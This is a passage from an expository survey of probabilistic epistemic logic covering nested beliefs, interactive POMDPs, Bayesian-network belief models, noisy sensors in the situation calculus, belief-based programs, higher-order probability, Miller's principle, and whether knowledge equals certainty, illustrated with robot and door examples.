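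Every world belongs to as many events in the list "p, q" as in the list "p or q, p and q". For example, a world where only p is true belongs to one event in each list, and a world where both are true belongs to two. The probabilities in the two lists therefore have the same sum. If p has probability at least 0.7, q at least 0.6 and "p or q" at most 0.9, then "p and q" has probability at least 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.4. With an axiom for this kind of inference, the system proves every formula that is true in all type spaces.

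Zhou studies Harsanyi type spaces, in which each agent is also certain of its own credences. Suppose the language has finitely many basic statements and allows only finitely many values of a. Zhou finds that there are then finitely many complete descriptions of what is true and what the agent believes if there is one agent, but as many as there are real numbers if there are two. A single agent's nested beliefs reduce to unnested ones, whereas a robot's beliefs about an engineer's beliefs about the robot's beliefs do not.

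### Planning around another agent's beliefs

Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, bring nested beliefs into planning. The agent's belief state is a distribution over pairs, each with a physical state and a model of the other agent. The model can include the other agent's belief state, sensors and rewards. The designer sets a level to keep the nesting finite. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on.

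Updating the agent's belief state then involves updating the other agent's belief state too. The agent uses each model to predict what the other agent will do, considers what the other agent might observe as a result, and revises the other agent's belief state for each possibility. It then weights the results by how well they fit its own observation.

Suppose that the engineer has read the sensor once and the robot has not. The robot assigns a probability of 0.58 to the engineer having a credence of 0.93 that the door is open, and 0.42 to the engineer having a credence of 0.14. The robot cannot observe the door's state or the engineer's credence, but in its model the engineer walks towards the door only if that credence is at least 0.9. If the robot sees the engineer walk towards the door, it can rule out 0.14, and its own credence that the door is open rises from 0.6 to 0.93.

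### A common prior in a Bayesian network

The designer of an interactive POMDP has to specify what the agent initially believes about the other agent's beliefs. Milch and Koller, in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2000), avoid this by assuming that all agents start with the same prior distribution and differ only in what they have observed. Their probabilistic epistemic logic is essentially a special case of Fagin and Halpern's.

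Each agent goes through numbered observation stages. At stage i, agent a has observed the values of certain variables, and two states are accessible from each other if these variables have the same values in both. Agents do not forget, so the set of observed variables can only grow. An agent's distribution at state s is the common prior P conditioned on the accessible states:

p_{a,i,s}(s′) = P(s′ | K_{a,i}(s)),

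where K_{a,i}(s) is the set of states accessible to a from s at stage i. The accessibility relation is therefore still in the model, but the language has no operator for knowledge. Its basic belief formula is Bel_{a,i}^{≥r} φ, meaning that agent a at stage i gives φ a probability of at least r. There is also a version for the probability of φ given ψ.

Their example is a fictional crisis. Iraq can buy anthrax and develop a missile to use it against American troops, who have received a vaccine. For ethical reasons, the United States has not run controlled trials of the vaccine, but Iraq may have tested it. To develop the missile, Iraq would have to use an old, fire-prone plant, and American satellites would detect a fire.

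In the basic model, Iraq has observed at stage 1 whether the vaccine works, while the United States has observed nothing. The prior probability that it works is 0.8. In some states Iraq is therefore certain that the vaccine works, and in others it is certain that the vaccine does not. The United States cannot tell these states apart, so it gives a probability of 0.8 to "Iraq is certain that the vaccine works". Its uncertainty about Iraq's belief comes entirely from its uncertainty about whether the vaccine works.

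To model the case where the United States might not know whether Iraq has tested the vaccine, Milch and Koller add two variables. One records whether Iraq has observed the result, and the other contains the observed result or the value "unknown". Iraq always observes both variables, but the United States need not observe either.

Listing all the states would be impractical, since their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. Milch and Koller represent the prior as a Bayesian network, a graph with a node for each variable and a table of probabilities for each node given its parents. To evaluate a formula about beliefs, their algorithm adds a node that is true exactly when the formula is true. The nodes for "not" and "or" work like logic gates. For a formula Bel_{a,i}^{≥r} φ, the algorithm finds the observations relevant to φ, computes the probability of φ for each combination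 of their values, and marks the combinations where that probability is at least r.

One question is whether Iraq, before deciding to attack, gives a probability of at least 0.8 to high or medium casualties. Iraq has observed five variables by then, but only two are relevant: whether the vaccine works and whether the missile is ready. The probability reaches 0.8 only if the vaccine fails and the missile is ready. In the model, the probability that Iraq has this belief is 0.16. Given that the vaccine does not work, the probability that Iraq has the belief rises to 0.8. The same method handles nested questions, such as whether Iraq thinks there is a probability of at least 0.3 that the United States will become at least 90% sure of the anthrax purchase if Iraq starts on the missile.

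Actions can also reveal beliefs. Milch and Koller assume that Iraq chooses rationally, and compute its decisions from its preferences and observations. With their numbers, buying anthrax is irrational for Iraq unless it has observed that the vaccine fails. At stage 2 the United States learns whether there has been a fire. A fire is strong evidence that Iraq is developing the missile, and therefore that it bought anthrax after observing that the vaccine fails. The United States therefore still believes with probability at least 0.8 that the vaccine works if and only if there is no fire. Before any observations are made, the probability that the United States will hold this belief equals the probability of no fire.

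The common prior is the most questionable assumption. It implies that agents disagree only because they have seen different things. Aumann proved in 1976 that agents with a common prior cannot have different credences in an event if those credences are common knowledge. Milch and Koller note that it may be impractical to include in the network every observation that led two parties to disagree. The alternative is to represent uncertainty about each agent's distribution directly, but this raises the question of whether to include an infinite hierarchy of distributions over distributions. Milch and Koller also assume that agents reason perfectly, and they derive decisions for only one agent, since predicting several strategic decision makers would require game theory.

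### Degrees of belief in a logic of action

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that their methods require a list of individual states. This is a serious restriction for a robot that must reason about many objects. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque (1999), in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, instead add probabilities to a first-order logic of action. In this logic it is easy to state that one of two conditions holds, or that all objects of some kind are fragile, without knowing which objects they are.

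A situation in the situation calculus is a history consisting of an initial situation and the actions performed since. Bacchus and colleagues represent a noisy movement as an action advance(x, y), where x is the distance the robot tries to move and y the distance it actually moves. The robot chooses x but not y, and cannot tell advance(3.0, 3.2) from advance(3.0, 2.8). Sensing works similarly, with x as the reading and y as the true value. The designer specifies which actions the robot cannot tell apart and how likely each one is. This likelihood can depend on the circumstances, for example to make the robot's movements less accurate on a slippery floor.

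Every accessible situation has a weight, and the robot's credence in φ is the share of the total weight that belongs to situations where φ is true. Suppose that the robot performs action a. For each situation s′ that was accessible and each action a′ that was possible there and that the robot cannot tell from a, the situation resulting from a′ gets

weight of s′ × likelihood of a′ in s′.

All other situations get a weight of 0. For a sensor reading, this rule gives ordinary conditioning, and for an exact movement, it transfers the weight of each situation to its successor.

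In one of their examples, a robot estimates its position on a line. Its sensor is right with probability 0.5 and reads one unit too high or too low with probability 0.25 each. The robot's movements have errors of the same size. The table gives the robot's credences in per cent.

| | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
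| Reads 11 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 29 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 11 again | 0 | 0 | 44 | 44 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads 11 a third time | 0 | 0 | 31 | 62 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to move forward by 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 31 | 40 | 19 | 2 |

After one reading of 11, the robot still considers 10 the most probable position, because it was so confident of 10 beforehand. The readings concentrate its credences and the movement spreads them out again. If all the errors and the initial credences follow normal distributions, the same rule gives the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking position.

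Unlike a POMDP, this logic represents knowledge as well as credence. For example, if a robot's sensor has a maximum error of 2 and all its readings are between 2.8 and 3.1, the robot knows that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8. Further readings of 3 keep raising its credence in values near 3, but they don't narrow the range it knows. This definition of knowledge matches the local-state account of distributed systems. Bacchus and colleagues show that we can treat the robot's record of what it has done, up to differences it cannot detect, as its local state.

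Modelling sensing actions explicitly also prevents a common mistake in conditioning. Suppose that a book may be in a room and the light may be on, with all four combinations equally probable. A robot can detect the book only if the light is on, so if it detects the book, it should be certain that the light is on. But if it conditions only on "the book is in the room", its credence that the light is on stays at 1/2. It should instead condition on having detected the book.

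### When the epistemic state is a set of distributions

Bacchus and colleagues work with discrete probabilities, and a successor, *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018), also covers continuous ones. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) presents a different extension, in which an epistemic state can be any set of distributions over possible worlds rather than a single distribution. The agent believes φ to degree r only if every distribution in the set gives φ the probability r. If a robot's set contains one distribution that gives "the door is open" 0.5 and another that gives it 0.6, the robot has no exact degree of belief in it. This does not settle whether the robot is uncertain about its own beliefs. A designer can use another operator, "only-believing", to specify exactly what a robot believes at the start and that it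 believes nothing else.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) uses a related logic to keep unneeded probabilities out of planning. It maps each action in a simple, noise-free program to a more detailed program that deals with noisy sensors and movements, and defines when the two programs are equivalent. A planner can then reason as if actions always succeeded, while the detailed programs handle the errors.

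Sets of distributions also arise when an agent has probabilities for some things but not others. In an example from *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025), a warehouse robot's action has a given outcome with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. An agent that does not know whether the light is on, and has no probability for it, is left with both distributions. The model represents this ignorance by an equivalence relation between states, as epistemic logic does. Halpern and Tuttle's example of a coin that depends on an input bit has the same structure.

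### Programs that branch on credences

These logics have led to programming languages in which an agent's credence can determine its next step. Laverny and Lang, in *From Knowledge-Based Programs to Graded Belief-Based Programs, Part I*, point out that a program that can test only what the agent knows cannot express the instruction "act if confidence in φ is high, otherwise use a sensor". Liu and Lakemeyer (2025), in *A Framework for Belief-based Programs and Their Verification*, study programs in which every action and sensor can be noisy and every test refers to the agent's beliefs. They give a language for specifying what such a program should achieve over time, and investigate when a computer can check whether the program does so.

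Gürtler and Kaminski (2025), in *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments*, present a language, pBLIMP, that keeps a belief state while a program runs. It builds on *Programming and reasoning with partial observability*, in which the belief state is only the set of states the environment could be in, much like a set of accessible worlds. In pBLIMP, each of these states also has a probability.

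Their main example is a patient who has a disease with probability 0.9. Each dose of medicine cures it with probability 0.25, and a test after each dose is correct 95% of the time. The program continues treatment while the probability that the patient is sick exceeds a threshold q. One dose lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.675, and a negative test then lowers it to about 0.10. A second dose and another negative test bring it below 0.005. With q = 0.05, the program would discharge the patient after two negative tests in a row but not after one.

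Gürtler and Kaminski developed a method for proving properties of such programs for all possible sequences of test results, even if a loop has no fixed limit on its number of iterations. They use it to prove that the probability of discharging a sick patient never exceeds q. Like the sender's knowledge that its packet arrived, this guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the medicine works less often than the program assumes, the true probability may be higher than q.

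The language also prevents a program from using information that the agent does not have. An ordinary "if" can test only observable variables. Otherwise Bob, who has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss, could write "if the coin landed heads, guess heads; otherwise guess tails" and win every time. A program can respond to a hidden variable only based on its probability, or after observing it.

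Two logics from 2026 apply probabilities to other kinds of uncertainty. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) is about an agent, Anne, who has a program that behaves in a definite way, but she is not sure which way. The logic assigns probabilities to the ways the program might work, so testing can make Anne more confident in it without ever making her fully certain. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) provides a language for stating how probable it is that an agent knows something, or that a statement will be true after a particular action. If the agent's ignorance leaves such a probability open, the language can express its lower and upper bounds.

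## Can an agent be uncertain about its own beliefs?

If an agent's ignorance leaves a probability open, the agent is uncertain in a different way from one that gives an event a probability of 0.6. Dix and colleagues' claim that beliefs are certain in Halpern and Tuttle's logic, but may be uncertain in their own, depends on what "uncertain belief" means. It could mean any of the following:

- A middling credence in an event. The robot gives "the door is open" a credence of 0.6.
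- A credence about the agent's own credence. The robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the statement that its credence in "open" is at least 1/2. This is a higher-order probability.
- An undetermined credence. The robot's state does not settle on one number for "open", only on an interval such as 0.1 to 0.3, or on a set of distributions.

Higher-order probabilities and undetermined credences both involve several candidate probabilities for the same event. Only a higher-order probability gives each candidate a weight, which the agent needs to take an average.

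### Probabilities of probabilities

In the logic of Halpern's paper on knowledge, belief and certainty, a probability formula can contain another probability formula. Suppose a weatherman announces that it is likely to rain tomorrow, but his forecasts have been wrong far more often than right. We might then give his announcement a probability below 1/3, which Halpern writes as

w(w(rain) ≥ 1/2) < 1/3.

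Here the inner w is the probability of rain that the weatherman claims to report, and the outer w is our own credence, so nobody in the example is unsure of their own credence. An example of such doubt would need both w's to belong to the same agent, and the semantics determines whether that doubt is possible.

In Halpern's simpler semantics, the agent is certain of all its own credences because it has the same distribution at every world. If that distribution gives "open" probability 0.6, the statement "my credence in 'open' is at least 1/2" is true at every world and so has probability 1. With 0.4, it is false at every world and has probability 0. Halpern remarks that the formula w(w(p) ≥ 1/2) < 1/3 has no equivalent without nesting, but with a single distribution it is true exactly when w(p) < 1/2.

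The remark is correct for Halpern's more general structures, which give each world its own distribution. Halpern introduces them to model a coin that may be fair or biased, and then an agent who "does not know his own probability function". Fagin and Halpern's structures are even more general.

### A robot that is unsure of its own credence

Suppose that the robot's credences depend on the actual state of the door as follows.

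| Actual world | Credence in "open" | Credence in "shut" |
|---|---|---|
| The door is open | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The door is shut | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Let p stand for "the door is open". The statement "my credence in p is at least 1/2" is true at the open world and false at the shut one. At the open world, the robot gives that world a probability of 0.9, so it also gives the statement 0.9:

w_r(w_r(p) ≥ 1/2) = 0.9.

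At the shut world, the robot gives the same statement a probability of only 0.2. At the open world, it gives the displayed formula 0.9 as well, because that formula is also true only at the open world.

This structure breaks uniformity, which requires an agent to have the same distribution at every world it gives a positive probability. At the open world, the robot gives the shut world probability 0.1, but its distribution there is different.

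It also breaks Miller's principle. For a single agent and any interval I, the principle is

w(φ | w(φ) ∈ I) ∈ I.

In words, given that your credence in φ lies in I, your credence in φ should lie in I. Written without division, for an interval I from a to b, this becomes

a · w(w(φ) ∈ I) ≤ w(φ ∧ w(φ) ∈ I) ≤ b · w(w(φ) ∈ I).

To test the robot, let I contain only the number 0.9. The robot's credence in p is 0.9 only at the open world, where p is true, so the conditional probability of p given that credence is 1 instead of 0.9. In the form without division, the middle term at the open world is 0.9, but both outer terms are 0.81. A test with a wider interval may not detect the failure. If I runs from 1/2 to 1, the conditional probability is still 1, which lies inside I.

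Halpern proves that a choice of worlds and distributions is uniform if and only if every instance of Miller's principle holds no matter which basic statements are true at which worlds. Uniformity is sufficient because an agent in a uniform structure is certain whether its credence in φ lies in I. If the agent is certain that its credence lies in I, conditioning on this does not change its credences. If it is certain that its credence lies outside I, all three terms in the principle are 0.

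This result also connects Miller's principle to KD45, the standard logic of belief. If we read the operator as "the agent is certain that", meaning w(φ) = 1, the axioms of KD45 are sound and complete for uniform structures. An agent that satisfies Miller's principle is therefore certain of which things it is certain of and which it is not. But an agent can satisfy KD45 without satisfying Miller's principle. The doubting robot does, because at both worlds it is certain of exactly those things that are true at both. In a language that can express only certainty, we cannot distinguish this robot from one that is sure of its own credence.

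Weaker constraints on higher-order probabilities are also possible. *Probability as a Modal Operator* (Frisch and Haddawy, 2013) discusses a minimal one suggested by Brian Skyrms: if an agent is certain that its credence lies in an interval, it does lie there. The robot satisfies this constraint, since any interval it is certain of must contain both 0.2 and 0.9. But it violates a stronger one, which requires an agent's credence to equal the average of the credences it thinks it might have. At the open world, this average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, but the robot's credence is 0.9.

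Frisch and Haddawy consider the minimal constraint reasonable for an agent that is uncertain about its own beliefs. They think Miller's principle is justified only if the agent's beliefs change solely through learning. They also report Henry Kyburg's objection that higher-order probabilities are unnecessary. We can treat the agent's credence as one more variable, like the state of the door, and use one ordinary distribution for both. However, Kyburg's argument assumes that the agent's credence equals the average, so it does not apply to this robot.

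### Experts and future selves

Miller's principle is more natural when the two credences belong to different people or different times. In Haim Gaifman's theory of higher-order probabilities, as Halpern describes it, an agent has one fixed distribution, while an expert's distribution can vary from world to world. The agent defers to the expert, so given that the expert's credence in rain is 0.7, the agent's is also 0.7. Gaifman uses a stronger version of the principle, in which the agent still defers after learning other facts about the expert's credences.

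An agent that defers to an expert must be certain that the expert is certain of its own distribution. If the agent learns exactly what the expert's distribution is, the agent becomes certain of this fact, and since it defers to the expert, the expert must be certain of it too. Halpern finds it unclear why only the expert's distribution should vary between worlds, and notes that the agent's can easily be allowed to vary as well.

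Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle applies the same idea to an agent's own future credences. If Pr_t is the agent's credence at time t, then for n > 0,

Pr_t(φ | Pr_{t+n}(φ) = a) = a,

provided that the condition has a positive probability. The ordinary robot satisfies this before it uses its sensor. It expects its credence in "open" to become 0.93 with probability 0.58 and 0.14 with probability 0.42. Given that its credence will be 0.93, the sensor is going to read "open", so the probability that the door is open is indeed 0.93. The average of the two future credences is 0.6, its present credence. This robot is uncertain of its future credence but certain of its present one. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers what happens if we set n = 0. The principle then relates an agent's present credence to itself, as in Halpern's one-agent version of Miller's principle.

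In a sufficiently rich language, no coherent agent can be certain of all its present credences. Consider the sentence "my credence in this sentence is below 1/2", and suppose the agent is certain of what its credence in it is. If that credence is below 1/2, the agent must be certain that the sentence is true, so its credence is 1. If it is at least 1/2, the agent must be certain that the sentence is false, so its credence is 0. Both cases are contradictory. Halpern's language avoids the problem because none of its formulas can refer to itself.

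*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that keeps improving its probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own current probabilities. It knows its own probabilities only up to a margin of error. It is nearly certain whether its credence in a statement lies between two bounds if that credence is further than the margin from both bounds. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero over time. But if the margin is currently 0.01 and the reasoner's credence is 0.501, it may be quite unsure whether its credence is above 1/2.

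### Are beliefs certain in Halpern's logics?

Dix and colleagues regard beliefs held with certainty as a special case of their framework. In their theorem about this case, certainty is credence 1 in something about the world, so an uncertain belief is an intermediate credence. The paper's introduction fits this reading, since it describes agents with only a partial, uncertain view of what is true in the world, such as an image-processing agent that considers a vehicle 60–70% likely to be a T72.

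In this sense, however, beliefs can be just as uncertain in Halpern and Tuttle's logic, where an agent can have an intermediate credence, such as a probability of 1/2 for heads.

If Dix and colleagues instead mean higher-order probabilities, their framework does not provide them. It assigns probabilities to objects such as the T80. A rule can require a condition's probability to lie in a certain interval, but the developer cannot attach a further probability to that requirement. When the surveillance agent checks whether the probability of a T80 is at least 0.5, it compares two numbers and gets a definite yes or no. In this respect, it behaves like an agent that is certain of its own credences.

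Their framework does allow undetermined credences. For example, the probability of a T80 at Loc2 can be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 in the structures compatible with the agent's state. Halpern and Tuttle's systems allow something similar for a different reason. If a coin's bias depends on an input bit that has no probability, the agent knows only that the probability of heads is 1/2 or 2/3.

| Sense of "uncertain belief" | Dix and colleagues | Halpern and Tuttle | Fagin and Halpern |
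|---|---|---|---|
| Middling credence in an event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Middling credence about one's own credence | No | No | Yes, if uniformity fails |
| Undetermined credence | Yes, for combinations of objects | Yes, if it depends on an input | Yes |

The claim is partly true of Halpern and Tuttle's probability spaces. These satisfy uniformity, so the agent assigns probability 0 or 1 to any statement about its own probabilities, even when it does not know what those probabilities are.

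It is false as a claim about Halpern's logics in general. Fagin and Halpern published a first version of their logic in 1988, eleven years before probabilistic agent programs, and the doubting robot is a legitimate structure in it. Dix and colleagues cite neither that work nor Halpern's paper on certainty. Their phrase "probabilities are assigned to the agents' beliefs" best fits the one of the three kinds of uncertainty that their own framework lacks and Fagin and Halpern's has.

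### Doubts about what one should believe

Although a logic can describe the doubting robot, such a robot would seem defective, because a program can usually look up its own credences. But Dorst's *Evidence* distinguishes being unsure what your credence is from being unsure what it should be. You might be certain that your credence is 0.7 and still wonder whether your evidence warrants 0.6 or 0.8. We can model this second kind of uncertainty in the same way if w(φ) stands for the credence that the evidence warrants.

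Dorst argues that such doubt can be rational because we should take disagreement seriously. Suppose you look at two spoons and are fairly confident that the top one is longer. Your colleague Disa has the same evidence but is less confident. If you were certain that your evidence warranted your confidence, you would conclude that Disa had misjudged it and ignore her opinion. Dorst thinks you should instead become less confident, so you cannot be certain what the evidence warrants. Some philosophers reject this premise and hold that someone who has judged the evidence correctly need not become less confident.

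The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents a similar puzzle. Aisha has strong evidence that she has enough fuel to fly to Hawaii, but then learns that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that can impair reasoning. It seems she should become less confident. Yet hypoxia does not affect how much fuel she has, so her evidence still seems to support her original conclusion.

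Miller's principle, which Dorst calls Reflection, rules out doubt about which credences your evidence warrants. Suppose the warranted view is either Imani's or your own. Imani is certain that hers is warranted, while you give each view 0.5. You then learn that the warranted credence in "Imani's view is warranted" is 0.5. Under Reflection, your credence in that statement should be 0.5. But only your view gives it 0.5, so your view must be the warranted one, and your credence in the statement should be 0.

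Dorst proposes a weaker principle, Trust, which uses lower bounds instead of exact values. Roughly, given that the warranted credence in a statement is at least t, your credence in it should be at least t. The doubting robot meets this condition for "open". If t is above 0.2 and at most 0.9, the warranted credence is at least t only at the open world, so the robot's conditional credence is 1. For lower values of t, both worlds remain possible, and its credence of 0.9 or 0.2 is high enough. The same holds for "shut". The robot's doubt may therefore be reasonable if its numbers represent what its evidence warrants. Dorst argues that an agent should always prefer to use free evidence exactly when Trust holds.

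Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, also argues that rational doubt of this kind is pervasive. On this view, our opinions need not always match our opinions about what we should think.

### Knowing what one probably does not know

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, defends the more extreme possibility that you can know something even though, on your own evidence, you almost certainly do not know it. He calculates these probabilities by conditioning a prior distribution over worlds on everything you know, so they are not your credences. Anything you know therefore has probability 1, but the probability that you know it may be lower.

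The main example is a clock with a single hand and no markings. Suppose the hand can point to any minute, and you can judge its position to within five minutes. At 4:00, the most you know is q, the statement that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. If the time were 4:01, you would know only that it was between 3:56 and 4:06, so you would not know q. The same reasoning applies to all other times, so 4:00 is the only time at which you know q.

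Eleven times are compatible with what you know at 4:00. If all positions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that you know q is therefore 1/11. In general it is 1/(2h + 1), where h is the number of positions within the margin on each side. If the hand could point to any second and your eyesight were the same, h would be 300 and the probability that you know q would be 1/601, even though you would still know q and q would still have probability 1.

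Accessibility in this model is not transitive. For all you know at 4:00, it could be 4:05, and for all you would know at 4:05, it could be 4:10, but at 4:00 you can rule out 4:10. Axiom 4, which philosophers call the KK principle, therefore fails, because at 4:00 you know that it is not 4:10 without knowing that you know it. Williamson also proves that Miller's principle for evidential probabilities holds exactly when accessibility is an equivalence relation, provided that there are finitely many worlds, each has a positive prior probability, and whatever the agent knows is true. So the principle holds for knowledge based on local states but fails for the clock.

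Defenders of local states could answer that an agent's internal state should determine what it knows. In a more detailed model, Williamson assumes that you know exactly where the hand appears to be. If it appears to be at 4:00 and is there, you know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. If it appears to be at 4:00 but is at 4:02, the error adds two minutes to your margin, and you know only that the time is between 3:53 and 4:07. What you know therefore depends on the actual time as well as on your internal state. When the appearance is accurate, the probability that you know q is again 1/11.

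If instead your knowledge depended only on the appearance, and appearances could be wrong by any amount, you would know nothing about the actual time. Similarly, the robot in the earlier examples never knows that the door is open, because its sensor can always be wrong. Local states guarantee introspection, but they leave such an agent ignorant of what its sensor measures. Williamson accepts failures of introspection so that agents with imperfect senses can still know things about the world.

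Improbable knowing also bears on whether an agent who knows each of many facts knows their conjunction. It may be very probable that the agent knows each fact, yet improbable that the agent knows them all, just as some of 1,000 packets may well be lost even if each one very probably arrives. Williamson maintains that the agent does know the conjunction. We are tempted to deny this because we mistake evidence that the agent lacks knowledge for a lack of knowledge.

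### Replies to Williamson

The clock example unrealistically treats your margin of error as fixed and known, since you would be unsure how good your eyesight was. Williamson allows for this by assuming that the margin is equally likely to be wider or narrower than its actual value. If it is wider, you do not know q. If it has its actual value, the probability that you know q is below 1/2, as before. If it is narrower, the probability is at most 1. So if the margin has its actual value with probability r, the overall probability that you know q is at most (1 − r)/2 + r/2 = 1/2. You can then know q when it is no more likely than not that you do, which is a less dramatic result than 1/601. Williamson adds that the probability can still be close to 0 if the margin varies only slightly.

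Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected to an earlier version of the argument. Williamson replies that they assume positions you cannot tell apart must look the same to you, when the positions may look different in ways you cannot detect. Raising the standard for knowledge does not avoid the result, because it widens the margin and makes the probability that you know even lower, unless the standard is so high that you learn nothing by looking at the clock.

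Other critics question whether these are the right models. Jeremy Goodman's *Inexact Knowledge without Improbable Knowing* (2013) is a direct reply. Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, derive what an agent knows from probabilities and what is normal, and apply their account to inexact measurements. Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, dispute Williamson's related use of formal models to motivate cases of justified true belief that fall short of knowledge. They challenge both his formal argument and his view of justification. Goodman and Salow also observe, in *Taking a Chance on KK*, that it is extremely natural to reason with the KK principle.

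If Williamson is right, knowledge can be a poor guide for an agent deciding what to do. Suppose that it is rational for Hamlet to act if and only if he knows some fact. He does know it, but his evidence makes it almost certain that he does not know it. Williamson concludes that it is rational for Hamlet to act, although he would have a good excuse for not acting. That excuse does not help someone designing a robot, who needs a rule the robot can follow. A robot cannot follow the rule "act if you know that the door is open" if it cannot work out whether it knows this. It could instead follow "act if your credence is at least 0.9", as long as it can read its own credence.

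## What each language can say: is knowledge just probability one?

If knowledge were just a level of credence, a robot that can read its own credence could also tell what it knows, and we would not need a separate operator K_i. The natural level to choose is 1, since someone who knows a fact has ruled out every world where it is false. To examine this proposal, Halpern writes Cert φ for w(φ) = 1, "the agent is certain that φ", and asks which laws certainty obeys.

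### Certainty obeys the logic of belief

Suppose that an agent has one probability distribution over a set of worlds, and that the set is finite or at most countable. Halpern proves that the laws of certainty are then exactly those of KD45, with Cert in place of K_i. It is easy to see why each axiom holds:

- Axiom K: if φ and φ ⇒ ψ both have probability 1, the worlds where either of them fails have a total probability of 0. At all other worlds ψ is true, so ψ has probability 1.
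- Axiom D: a contradiction is true at no world, so its probability is 0.
- Axioms 4 and 5: with a single distribution, the agent is certain of all its own credences, including whether its credence in φ is 1.

Axiom T fails, as it did for the robot that took it for granted that a shut door was open and so gave the actual world probability 0.

Certainty obeys no laws beyond those of KD45. Any formula that KD45 does not refute is true at some world s of a finite structure in which the worlds accessible from s are all accessible from one another. If we give these worlds equal probabilities that sum to 1, the agent is certain of exactly what is true at all of them. The formula is therefore still true at s, so no law of certainty can exclude it.

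False certainties occur only at worlds with probability 0. If φ is false at a world with positive probability, then ¬φ has positive probability and the agent is not certain of φ. Since there are at most countably many worlds, those with probability 0 together have probability 0. If every world has positive probability, there are no false certainties, so axiom T holds. Halpern proves that the laws of certainty are then exactly those of S5.

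An agent with a false certainty cannot detect it. Halpern shows that a formula is a theorem of S5 if and only if the agent is certain of it in every structure of this kind, including those with worlds of probability 0. Axiom T is a theorem of S5, so the agent is always certain that whatever it is certain of is true. Further evidence does not reveal the error either, because conditioning never lowers a credence of 1. If the robot is certain that the door is open and its sensor then reads "shut" ten times, the robot will conclude that all ten readings were wrong.

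### A number drawn at random

Certainty and knowledge differ more when there are uncountably many worlds. Suppose someone draws a real number uniformly from 0 to 1, so that the probability that it lies in an interval equals the interval's length. Each number then has probability 0, so "the number is not 0.5" has probability 1. But the agent does not know that the number is not 0.5, because 0.5 is as possible as any other number. We cannot remove this difference by deleting the worlds with probability 0, because that would delete every world.

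The result that false certainties almost never occur is also less clear here. If the language contains the statement "the number is not x" for every real number x, the agent has a false certainty at every world, because whatever number comes up, the agent was certain that it would not. The result still holds if the language has only countably many statements, for instance one for each fraction, because each statement is a false certainty only in a set of worlds with probability 0, and countably many such sets together also have probability 0.

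Halpern's preliminary report only sketches how to extend the theory to uncountable sets, and part of the sketch fails for this example. With countably many worlds, Cert works like K_i if we count the worlds with positive probability as accessible. For the general case, Halpern proposes to count the worlds that belong to every set with probability 1. No number belongs to all of these sets, because removing any single number from the interval leaves a set with probability 1. So no world would be accessible, and the agent would know every statement, including contradictions, even though it is not certain of contradictions.

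Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, argues for a similar gap between certainty and belief, in which someone can rationally have credence 1 in a proposition without believing it. If that is right, we cannot define rational belief as credence at or above a threshold, even if the threshold is 1.

### What each language leaves out

Whether a door is open with probability 0.6 or 0.9, the same two worlds have positive probability, one where it is open and one where it is shut. Every formula built from Cert therefore has the same truth value in both cases, however deeply we nest the operators. The same is true of K_i if both worlds are accessible. Adding copies of worlds, such as using three open-door worlds and two shut-door worlds to represent 0.6, makes no difference because K_r p depends only on whether p is true at all of them.

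Conversely, a language with probabilities but no K_i cannot express knowledge. Suppose one structure has a single world, where the door is open, and a second structure also has an accessible world with probability 0, where the door is shut. At the open world, the robot gives that world probability 1 in both structures, so every formula about its probabilities has the same truth value in both. But K_r p is true in the first structure and false in the second, so no formula about probabilities is equivalent to K_r p in general. Adding Fagin and Halpern's conditions of consistency, uniformity and state-determined probability would not change this, because both structures satisfy all of them.

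An accessible world can also be missing from the agent's probability space. In Halpern and Tuttle's example of the input bit, agent 2 assigns probability 1 to the bit's actual value without knowing what that value is.

With countably many worlds, K_i φ and w_i(φ) = 1 coincide for every φ if the following two conditions hold at each world s:

- Every world to which agent i gives positive probability at s is accessible from s. Whatever the agent knows then has probability 1.
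- Every world accessible from s has positive probability for agent i at s. Whatever has probability 1 is then something the agent knows.

These conditions do not require introspection. In Williamson's example of the unmarked clock, every accessible time has positive probability on your evidence, so knowledge and evidential probability 1 coincide although axiom 4 fails. Halpern's results also cover such cases. If the distribution can vary from world to world, certainty obeys axiom T when each world has positive probability under its own distribution, and axiom 4 when the relation "gives positive probability to" is transitive. Axiom D always holds because the probabilities sum to 1, so at least one is positive.

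### Making knowledge and certainty coincide

Jan van Eijck's system, which *Implementation of Model Checking for EPL* (2013) documents, satisfies both conditions by construction. Each agent a has an equivalence relation between worlds and gives every world u a positive rational weight l_a(u). The agent's probability for φ at a world w is the share of the weight of the accessible worlds that belongs to those where φ is true:

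P_a(φ) = (sum of l_a(u) over worlds u accessible from w where φ is true) / (sum of l_a(u) over all worlds u accessible from w).

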